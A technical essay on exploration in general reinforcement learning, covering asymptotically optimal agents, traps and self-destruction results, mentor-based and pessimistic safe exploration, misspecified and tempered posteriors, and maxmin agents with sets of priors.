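A Bayes-optimal agent with a bad universal prior can keep playing an inferior arm forever, because it expects to lose more by experimenting than it would gain. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The right kind of exploration lets it learn to act optimally in every computable environment, whatever positive weights its prior gives them. But this exploration can also lead the agent into traps that a Bayes-optimal agent would have avoided.

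### Three forms of asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a weak and a strong version of this goal. Let *V* be the discounted reward an agent can expect from now on, scaled so that receiving the highest reward forever is worth 1. The agent's shortfall at step *t* is

$$d_t = V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t),$$

the best possible value in the true environment μ minus the value of the agent's own policy π, given the history *h<sub>t</sub>* so far. Later work added a version "in mean", which averages over possible runs. An agent has one of these properties if it meets the condition in every environment of a given class, usually all computable ones.

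| Form | Condition | Serious mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d<sub>t</sub>* tends to 0 with probability one | Infinitely many, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |
| In mean | The expected value of *d<sub>t</sub>* tends to 0 | Infinitely many, if they become ever less probable |
| Strong | *d<sub>t</sub>* tends to 0 with probability one | Only finitely many |

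The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Like PAC-MDP, all three compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck in a state where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, and Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof that holds for any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments.

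In one example environment, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other starts a detour without reward. The detour is longer the later it starts, so that starting it at step *t* leaves the agent with a value of at most 1/*t*. If the agent took the detour infinitely often, it would eventually expect almost no value each time it started it, because it learns to predict the value of its own policy.

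But the environment is deterministic, so the agent's observations never lower the environment's probability below its prior weight *w*. The agent therefore always expects at least 0.5*w* from its best policy, which contradicts the previous step once *t* is large. So the agent must stop taking the detour at some point. A second environment can behave identically up to that point and then have a reward of 1 per step at the end of the detour, which the agent will never find.

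Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The dogmatic prior required a special choice of weights, whereas this argument works for any positive weights.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simpler example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other, which we can picture as pulling a lever, yields 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the lever never working and 1/4 to it working from the start, and divides the remaining 1/4 among later starting times.

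At the beginning, one pull is worthwhile because it raises the agent's value from 0.50 to about 0.59. But if the agent pulls at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will ever work falls to 1/103. Another pull would then have a value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. Any failure from step 9 onwards has the same effect. If the lever starts working at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

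### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent has a fixed list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits its experience were the true one. At step *t* it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/*t*, and the burst lasts about log *t* steps. The agent needs bursts rather than single random actions because some rewards come only after a long unbroken series of unrewarded actions. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

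The agent spends only about 100 of its first million steps exploring, in about 14 bursts of random actions, but it may take extremely long to find anything. With γ = 0.9, the next 22 steps account for 90 per cent of the discounted value, and bursts reach that length only after more than a billion steps. Even then, with two actions to choose from, 22 random choices match a particular plan only once in about four million bursts, and the agent starts only about 7 more bursts each time its age grows a thousandfold.

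BayesExp, a later Bayesian agent by Lattimore and Hutter, explores only when it expects to gain more information than a slowly falling threshold. It then follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon, the number of steps that hold nearly all of the remaining discounted value. The rest of the time it acts Bayes-optimally. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments too, provided its effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken.

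Another approach ignores the prior weights. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proposes an agent that picks the environment with the highest predicted reward and follows the best policy for it. If an observation contradicts that environment, the agent discards it and picks another. If the agent does receive the predicted reward, it earns at least as much as it could have expected in the true environment.

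For a finite class of deterministic environments, this method limits the number of steps on which the agent's value falls more than a given amount short of the optimum. With 100 environments and γ = 0.9, the unscaled value, which can be at most 10, falls more than 0.1 short on at most about 4,600 steps. The method also works for finite classes of stochastic environments and for compact classes, but not for the class of all computable environments. For example, an optimistic agent might consider every possible time at which the lever could start working. However many pulls have failed, the next one would bring a reward in some environment the agent still considers possible, so if the lever never works, the agent pulls it forever and gets no reward.

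Optimism can be rational even though it conflicts with maximizing expected reward under a prior. In *Rationality, optimism and guarantees in general reinforcement learning*, Sunehag and Hutter formulate axioms of rationality that allow optimism for agents with limited resources.

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a version of Thompson sampling that draws a new environment after each effective horizon. They prove that it is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class, finite or infinite, if the class contains the true environment and the prior gives every environment in it positive weight.

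As in bandits, the sampler keeps returning to policies that are good in the true environment. The results refute environments whose predicted rewards were too high and lower the weight of those whose predicted rewards were too low. Even a sampler with a dogmatic prior would eventually draw an environment that doesn't punish disobedience, and disobey. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

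Exploration of this kind can lose reward even when no mistake is permanent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one arm is known to pay slightly less than 1. One of the other arms, the agent doesn't know which, pays 1, and the rest pay 0. If the known arm pays 0.99 and there are 100 candidates for the best arm, a sampler that redraws every round tries an average of about 50 arms that pay 0, losing about 50 units of reward. An agent that always plays the known arm loses 1 unit in 100 rounds.

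Researchers achieved the strong form last. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can have it, at least with a computable discount function. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoided this limit by using random exploration. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* explores less and less often but never stops.

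Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, considers exploratory expeditions of every length *m*. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability proportional to the expected information gain, capped at 1/(*m*²(*m*+1)). Because its prior has finite entropy, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of exploring tends to zero. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its effective horizon stays bounded.

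This guarantee also applies only in the distant future. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition, so the probability of choosing a particular five-step expedition five times in a row is at most 1 in 76 billion. Inq also explores to gain information that has no bearing on reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account and uses it to derive a necessary and sufficient condition for asymptotic optimality.

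### When one mistake is permanent

Suppose now that the first pull of the lever fixes the reward for that step and every later one, at 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The safe action still gives a reward of 0.5, and the two worlds look identical until the agent pulls the lever.

Never pulling the lever is the best policy in the second world but loses 0.5 per step in the first. An agent can't tell which world it is in, so it has to pull the lever eventually to be asymptotically optimal in both. In the second world it earns nothing after pulling, but no policy could earn anything from that point, so the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal.

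No exploration strategy can solve this problem. If the agent first pulls the lever at step τ, its regret over *T* steps is 0.5(τ−1) in the good world and 0.5(*T*−τ+1) in the bad one. These add up to 0.5*T* for every τ, so every policy has regret of at least 0.25*T* in one of the two worlds. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls if its probability for the good world exceeds one half. No data can correct that probability before the agent decides, so the result depends entirely on the prior.

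The main theorem of the 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows how general the problem is. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable type of situation in which a fixed sequence of actions, or a computable policy followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability.

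The theorem relies on a "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only finitely often, despite endless opportunities. Some computable environment matches the true one until the agent tries the sequence one more time than that, and then gives the highest reward forever. The agent never makes that extra try, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second environment, it would keep missing the chance of a value of 1, and its own value would not approach 1, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

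The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If some sequence of actions has just a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts. It can escape destruction only by losing access to every sequence that could destroy it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose this access only by losing many ordinary abilities. They acknowledge that this isn't true of every agent, since a chess program that can't destroy itself is not incapacitated.

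For weakly optimal agents, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible a regular share of the time. BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampler try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and agents that explore as rarely as Lattimore and Hutter's might survive for a long time. But the danger can come long before the benefit, because a trap may be one action away while the best policy takes many steps to discover. The theorem also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. If the designer can exclude environments with absurd rewards for dangerous behaviour, the agent no longer has a reason to try everything, but it depends on its prior again. AIXI gives up exploring, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that this seems reasonable.

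### When the agent can recover

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming there are no traps, often by considering only ergodic MDPs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a different condition, recoverability, which compares an agent that has followed the best policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy until step *t* and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step *t* onwards tends to zero as *t* grows.

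In a recoverable environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step tends to zero. This holds if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The result covers the Thompson sampler of Leike and colleagues.

Recoverability depends on discounting as well as on the environment. Suppose an agent can always return from a worthless region to a rewarding one in ten steps. With γ = 0.9, being in the worthless region reduces the agent's value by 65 per cent, however many steps it has already taken, so the environment is not recoverable. With discount weights *e*<sup>−√*t*</sup>/√*t*, 90 per cent of the remaining weight falls on about the next 470 steps at step 10,000 and the next 4,600 at step one million, so losing ten steps matters less and less as the agent ages.

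A stricter condition also gives a rate. Suppose there is a fixed limit on the total reward an agent can lose by being in a bad state instead of a good one, and that this limit holds in every MDP the prior allows. If there are finitely many states and actions, a posterior sampler can then learn without ever restarting. As γ approaches 1, its Bayes regret per step is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

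Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces this quantity from 0.21 to 0.03. The constant that multiplies it grows with the limit on losses and with the complexity of the set of MDPs. But the bound is on Bayes regret, so it assumes a correct prior, and the designer must know in advance that there are no traps.

### Mentors and pessimism

An agent that may face traps can leave exploration to someone who knows how to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which usually acts Bayes-optimally and explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes a bounded effective horizon and a prior that gives positive weight to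 the mentor's true policy.

In one test, Mentee acted in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampler, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The test shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, but few real mentors know the location of every trap.

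Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring. In the lever example, if Mentee starts with a probability of 0.6 that the lever is good, it will pull the lever as soon as it acts on its own beliefs. A mentor who avoids the lever doesn't prevent this, because Mentee keeps separate beliefs about the mentor and the environment. It learns that the mentor avoids the lever but doesn't treat this as evidence that the lever is dangerous.

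Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter design by Kosoy for fully observable environments with finitely many states. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total regret is finite if the mentor always has a positive probability of choosing the best action. This rule would keep the agent from pulling the lever until the mentor had pulled it. However, the rule doesn't carry over to general environments, where the same situation may never occur twice.

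A pessimistic agent can avoid the lever without a mentor. It chooses the plan with the highest minimum expected reward across a range of plausible models, which Cohen and colleagues list as one approach to safe exploration. As long as that range includes the world where the lever is fatal, the agent takes the safe 0.5, even if it thinks the lever is probably good. If the lever is actually good, the agent loses 0.5 in every step and never finds out unless a mentor pulls the lever.

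## What if no model in the prior is true, and do tempered posteriors help?

The guarantees for exploring agents and for Thompson sampling assume that the prior gives the true environment some weight. An agent whose prior omits it still updates by Bayes' rule, and in the simplest cases its posterior moves to the least inaccurate model it has. The usual measure of inaccuracy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

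$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where *P* is the true distribution of an observation and *Q* is the model's. It is zero only if the two are identical. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by their likelihood ratio, so after *n* observations the logarithm of the odds has moved by about *n* times the difference between their divergences. Even a small difference eventually gives nearly all the weight to the closer model.

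Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the models closest to the truth. If there are several, it need not settle on any of them. Suppose an agent considers the success rates 0.4 and 0.6 when the true rate is 0.5. A success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5 and a failure divides them by 1.5, so the odds are always equally likely to rise or fall. After 10,000 observations the agent will usually be more than 99 per cent sure of one rate, but it will keep switching between the two forever. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to much larger classes of models, where how fast the posterior converges depends on how complex the class is and how much prior weight lies near the closest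 models.

The model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth can recommend the wrong action. Suppose an arm has a true success rate of 0.8, the agent considers only the rates 0.5 and 0.99, and a second arm is known to give a reward of 0.6. The rate 0.99 is numerically nearer to 0.8 and would lead the agent to the better arm. But its divergence from the truth is 0.43, against 0.19 for the rate 0.5, because failures are almost impossible under 0.99. A failure is 50 times as likely under 0.5, while a success is only about twice as likely under 0.99. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the odds have shifted towards 0.5 by a factor of about 18 billion. The agent then plays the known arm and earns 0.2 less per round on average than it could, and more data about the other arm would only make it more confident in the rate 0.5.

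### The closest model depends on what the agent does

In that example the data could have come from anyone. When the agent collects its own data, a model's fit depends on which actions the agent takes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore weight the divergence for each action *a* by the share of the time σ(*a*) that the agent takes it:

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\, D\big(P_a\,\|\,P_{a,\theta}\big).$$

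A model's errors about an action the agent never takes have no effect on this sum. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that is optimal for some belief, where the belief gives weight only to the models that best fit the data this behaviour produces. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. (Their proof adds small random changes to the payoffs.)

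One of their examples shows why it may not converge. A seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in more revenue on average, 68 against 20. The seller assumes that sales at price *x* average *a* − *bx*, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which the seller has ruled out.

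If the seller keeps charging 2, the best-fitting line has *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. It predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the seller switches to 10. If the seller keeps charging 10, the best-fitting lines correctly predict 2 sales at that price. But they also predict at least 26.8 sales at a price of 2, for revenue of at least 53.6, so the seller switches back.

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) had already found that a seller can cycle in this way. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), Nyarko's seller cycles because the beliefs that best fit the data from each action make another action optimal. The 2026 paper also finds cycles when the true parameters lie within the range the agent considers but the prior gives those exact values zero probability.

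The frequencies of an agent's actions can settle even when the actions themselves never do. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) proved in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that beliefs eventually follow the frequencies of past actions, and that these frequencies converge in some of Nyarko's examples. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, the only equilibrium is to charge the low price 35 times out of 36. The high price starts to look better if the seller charges the low price more often than that, and the low price starts to look better if the seller charges it less often. The frequency should therefore settle at 35/36, for an average loss of only 1.3 out of 68. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto also give examples where the frequencies never settle.

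*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the concept to environments with states, such as a market where a sale today affects the chance of a sale tomorrow but the seller doesn't realize it.

### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

When the model class contains the true model, most errors in the prior only delay Thompson sampling from finding the best arm, because it keeps trying any arm that might be best. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* shows that Thompson sampling can lose this protection when it has two models and both are wrong. If the models recommend different arms, the result depends on which model better fits the data from each arm.

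The paper applies its theory to a seller who is wrong about how strongly sales respond to price. For a numerical version, suppose the seller considers two demand curves, 12 − *x* and 8 − *x*. The first recommends a price of 6 and the second a price of 4. Here is how they compare with two possible true curves:

| True demand | Price | Actual sales | Sales predicted by 12 − *x* | Sales predicted by 8 − *x* | Better fit | Revenue |
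|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 − 2*x* | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 − *x* | 18 |
| 15 − 2*x* | 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 12 − *x* | 28 |
| 7.5 − 0.5*x* | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 12 − *x* | 27 |
| 7.5 − 0.5*x* | 4 | 5.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 − *x* | 22 |

If true demand is 15 − 2*x*, each price produces evidence for the model that recommends the other price. The paper calls this case self-defeating and proves that the posterior fluctuates forever, with a stable long-run distribution. In this example, the evidence is equally strong at both prices, so the seller charges each price half the time and loses an average of 5 per period.

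If true demand is 7.5 − 0.5*x*, each price produces evidence for the model under which it is optimal. In this self-confirming case, the posterior converges to one of the two models, and which one depends on early luck. A seller who starts from even odds has a 50% chance of ending up at the price of 4 and losing 5 per period. The chance of trying the other price never reaches zero, but it shrinks so fast that the seller eventually stops trying it. Liu and Li's argument that the posterior rarely moves away from the true model doesn't apply, because neither model is true.

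In the remaining case, one model fits better at both prices and the posterior converges to it. The seller then does well only if the better price is optimal under that model.

The models and the truth determine which of these cases applies, but the seller's decision rule can also affect whether it settles down. According to the paper, a seller with the same wrong slope would settle on a stable price if it considered a continuous range of intercepts and always maximized expected revenue. With more models, the conditions for endless fluctuation among all of them are harder to meet, so a sampler will more typically end up with one or a few.

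### Tempered posteriors

If the models are wrong, their likelihoods may overstate what the data show, so one proposed remedy is to make the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)^{\eta}\; p(\theta).$$

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. With η = 0 the agent never learns, and with η above 1 it gives the data more weight than they should have under the model.

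Starting from the sceptical Beta(1,3) prior, 30 successes in 40 plays of an arm give a Bayesian posterior of Beta(31,13), with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Tempering with η = 0.5 counts each observation as half an observation and gives Beta(16,8), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The tempered posterior is wider, but also closer to the prior mean of 0.25. Tempering therefore delays the correction if the model is right and only the prior weights are wrong.

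*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that tempering is still Bayesian because every tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for some other likelihood and prior. But for success rates, this other prior depends on the number of observations, so nobody could specify it before knowing how much data would arrive.

Tempering multiplies every change in the log odds by η, which affects how fast the odds move but not their direction. In the example with the rates 0.5 and 0.99, the same 100 observations would move the odds towards 0.5 by a factor of about 130,000 instead of 18 billion, and the agent would still choose the wrong arm. Tempering doesn't help the seller with two wrong demand curves either. In the self-defeating case the seller would still charge each price half the time, and in the self-confirming case it would still have an even chance of ending up at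 the worse price. To change the direction, the designer has to add better models or use an agent that doesn't rely on a single distribution, such as an infra-Bayesian agent.

### When the posterior spreads over bad models

Tempering can help when the posterior fails to concentrate on the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a simple case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They tossed a fair coin to generate each pair (*X*, *Y*). On heads, *X* was uniform between −1 and 1, and *Y* was pure noise with mean 0. On tails, both were 0.

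The learner fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. But the best prediction, *Y* = 0 for every *X*, was the simplest polynomial, had substantial prior weight, and was the closest model in KL divergence. The points at (0,0) lie exactly on this line, so they should have made the problem easier.

Instead, as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex polynomials that predicted badly. This happened because the posterior depends on how much probability the whole mixture of models assigns to the data. A mixture of wiggly curves that agree at *X* = 0 and disagree elsewhere has little spread at 0 and a lot elsewhere, so it imitates the real noise, which no single model in the class can do.

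This doesn't contradict Berk's result or its extensions, because they require conditions that the example violates. Grünwald and van Ommen showed the failure in simulations but did not prove it. In a related test with a single model of high but fixed dimension, Bayes' rule eventually recovered, but only after far more data than it would have needed with a correct model.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data:

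1. It takes a list of candidate values, starting with 1 and going down in equal ratios.
2. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. It records how badly a model drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next observation, on average. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to what happened.
4. It adds up the losses and picks the η with the lowest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

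Choosing η by Bayesian methods doesn't work, even though the calculation is almost the same as in SafeBayes. Suppose half the posterior weight is on a model that gave the next observation a probability of 0.9 and half on one that gave it 0.1. The Bayesian method averages the probabilities to 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69. SafeBayes averages the two models' log losses, which gives 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior whose models disagree, while the Bayesian method lets their errors cancel out and tends to choose an η close to 1.

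In one run with 100 observations, about half of them at (0,0), SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Ordinary Bayes also predicted well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0,0). Across their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than Bayes' rule when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. They leave open how often real data cause this problem. The data in their example come from a fixed source, whereas a bandit agent using SafeBayes could test its predictions only for the arms it had played.

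### Tempering and optimism in Thompson sampling

In a bandit, a wider posterior also makes a Thompson sampler explore more. Suppose an arm starts with a uniform prior and has 2 successes and 8 failures, while another arm has a known mean reward of 0.5. An ordinary sampler tries the uncertain arm again with probability 0.03, and a tempered sampler with η = 0.5 does so with probability 0.11. Tempering therefore cuts the average wait for another try from about 30 rounds to 8. This helps if the arm is good and its early results were unlucky, but it wastes more rounds if the arm is bad.

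Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2023) analysed this method in *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors*. One of their regret bounds matches the bound for an improved version of UCB, up to constants. The prior only needs a density that is positive, continuous and bounded. This mainly protects against badly placed prior weight, since a positive density excludes no value of the model's parameters.

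*Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) gives a regret bound for priors over whole functions. The bound contains the factor 1/√(1−η), so it becomes useless as η approaches 1. This is a limitation of the proof and doesn't mean that ordinary Thompson sampling (η = 1) does badly.

Tempering cannot make up for data the agent never collects. Zhang (2021) gives an example in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. All *N* of an agent's models predict a reward of 0.5 from the first arm. The true model predicts a reward of 1 from the second arm, while the others predict at most 0.4, and the prior gives every model a weight of 1/*N*. As long as the agent plays the first arm, all the models predict its rewards equally well. Their likelihoods stay equal when raised to any power η, so the posterior remains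 equal to the prior. With a million models, Thompson sampling therefore has only a 1 per cent chance of trying the second arm even once in 10,000 rounds.

Zhang's solution is to favour models that predict high rewards. Feel-Good Thompson sampling draws from

$$p(\theta) \exp\Big(-\sum_s \big[\eta\,(f_\theta(x_s,a_s) - r_s)^2 - \lambda \min(b,\, f_\theta(x_s))\big]\Big),$$

where *x<sub>s</sub>* is the situation in round *s*, *a<sub>s</sub>* is the arm played and *r<sub>s</sub>* is the reward. The first term measures how well the model predicted past rewards. The second adds a bonus for the highest reward *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x<sub>s</sub>*) that the model thought possible in that round, up to a limit *b*. In the example, the true model gains weight in every round, even while the agent plays the first arm. With λ = 0.01, the bonus alone brings the true model to even odds after about 2,800 rounds.

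Suppose there are *K* arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, and the best of the *N* models is never wrong about an average reward by more than δ. With a suitable λ, Zhang's bound on the expected regret is

$$4\sqrt{(K+2)\,T\log N} + 12\sqrt{K+2}\;\delta\,T.$$

If δ = 0, this bound matches the best possible worst-case rate. It depends on the prior weight *p* = 1/*N* of the true model only through √log(1/*p*), whereas Liu and Li's worst case for ordinary Thompson sampling with two models grows as 1/√*p*. But the designer gives up the very low regret that Liu and Li guarantee when a confident prior is right.

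The second term arises because no model in the prior is true, and it grows with every round. With two arms and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 0.24 per round, 24 times the error in the model. The designer also needs a good estimate of δ to choose λ. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give guarantees with a similar extra term for agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy.

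Zhang's method uses tempering as well as optimism. The proof sets η = 0.25, while Bayes' rule uses η = 2 for the noisiest Gaussian rewards that the theorem covers, so the data count for an eighth as much. For linear bandits with *d* weights and a very wide prior, the method reaches the optimal rate of *d*√*T*, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for samplers with widened posteriors were higher by a factor of √*d*. In a simulation with 100 weights, the bonus also reduced regret compared with ordinary Thompson sampling. But the modified posterior usually has no simple formula, so the agent has to sample from it approximately.

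### When sharper posteriors do better

Experiments with neural networks suggest the opposite. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that Bayesian networks classified images much better when the posterior was sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives. They raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is now a temperature below 1. The resulting improvement is called the cold posterior effect. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) shows that tempering the likelihood alone can produce the same effect, with η = 1/*T* and an adjusted prior, so a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to η = 10.

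This might not help a reinforcement learning agent, because an overconfident agent may stop exploring too early. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) tested it using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action. The agent trains the network by reducing its temporal difference (TD) error, the gap between its estimate for one step and the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next. The Bayesian version treats the network's weights as unknown and assumes that both the weights and the TD errors follow normal distributions.

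The agent drew networks from the posterior with ten parallel sampling processes and explored by following one sampled network for several steps at a time, as in Thompson sampling. Van der Vaart and colleagues tried the temperatures 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, where 0 means using only the most probable weights. They ran each setting 50 times on four simplified Atari games and 40 times on Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration.

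Lower temperatures gave better results on the Atari games, even on Breakout, for which the agent had been tuned at *T* = 1. In Deep Sea, an ensemble of networks trained at *T* = 0 did better than the Bayesian agent.

These results don't show that Bayes' rule was at fault. Raising a normal distribution to the power 10 gives another normal distribution, with a standard deviation √10 times smaller. The posterior at *T* = 0.1 is therefore exactly what Bayes' rule gives when the standard deviation is 0.18 instead of 0.56 for the TD errors and 0.53 instead of 1.68 for the weights. Both values lie within the ranges that van der Vaart and colleagues searched when they tuned the agent, so they probably missed a better setting in their 90 trials.

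They also looked for the cause in the assumptions, starting with the prior. They trained ordinary Q-learning agents on 18 tasks and found that the networks' final weights included more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better. They also learned a separate prior for each layer of the network from these weights, leaving out the four Atari games they used for testing.

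In 30 runs per setting, replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior significantly improved the agent at *T* = 1, without any retuning. The learned prior improved it further and nearly closed the gap with *T* = 0 on three of the four games. Neither change made much difference at *T* = 0, so the better priors seem to have corrected the agent's uncertainty rather than its best estimate.

The assumption about TD errors was harder to fix. Statistical tests rejected both the normal distribution and a common alternative, the logistic distribution, on all 19 tasks. The errors also had very different shapes in different tasks, so no single likelihood will probably suit them all. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a separate likelihood to each Atari game using the errors of an agent they had already trained on it, information that a new agent wouldn't normally have.

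With these likelihoods and the learned prior, *T* = 1 did better than *T* = 0 on three of the four games, with 10 runs per setting. On the fourth, Asterix, the agent learned nothing. Van der Vaart and colleagues conclude that realistic likelihoods close the cold posterior gap, but every version with a fitted likelihood scored well below the agents that had only the learned prior. They had predicted that the network would be hard to train, because the fitted likelihoods have sharp peaks while TD errors are widely spread early in training.

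## Can an agent use a set of priors instead of one?

Tempering changes how far data move an agent's beliefs, but the designer still has to pick one prior. A designer who can't decide between several priors can instead give the agent all of them, without saying which is more likely. The agent can then choose the action with the best worst-case result across the set. But such an agent often explores less than a Bayesian one, and it may abandon its own plans halfway through.

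### Ellsberg's urn

The classic argument for sets of priors is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and a bet on a colour pays 1 if the ball is that colour.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance if 15 to 45 balls are blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Blue | unknown | 0.17 |
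| Red or green | unknown | 0.50 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 0.67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single prior can explain both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second, which only adds green to both sides, requires the reverse. These people are avoiding ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty.

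Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows both choices. The agent has a set of priors 𝒫 and values an action *a* at its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(a) = \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)].$$

The agent then picks the action with the highest *V*, so the rule is called maxmin expected utility. The last column of the table uses a set of priors from *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002), where the probability of blue ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. With this set, the maxmin agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

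### Updating every prior, or only some

There is no agreed way to update a set of priors. The simplest method applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Suppose the set contains the uniform prior Beta(1,1) and the sceptical prior Beta(1,3). After 3 successes and 1 failure, the posterior means are 0.67 and 0.50, so the agent values the arm at the lower value, 0.50. After 30 successes and 10 failures, the means are almost equal and little ambiguity remains.

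This method fails if the set includes very confident priors. Beta(1,1000000) still has a mean of 0.00003 after those forty plays. An agent that included every Beta prior to be open-minded would therefore value the arm at zero no matter what it saw.

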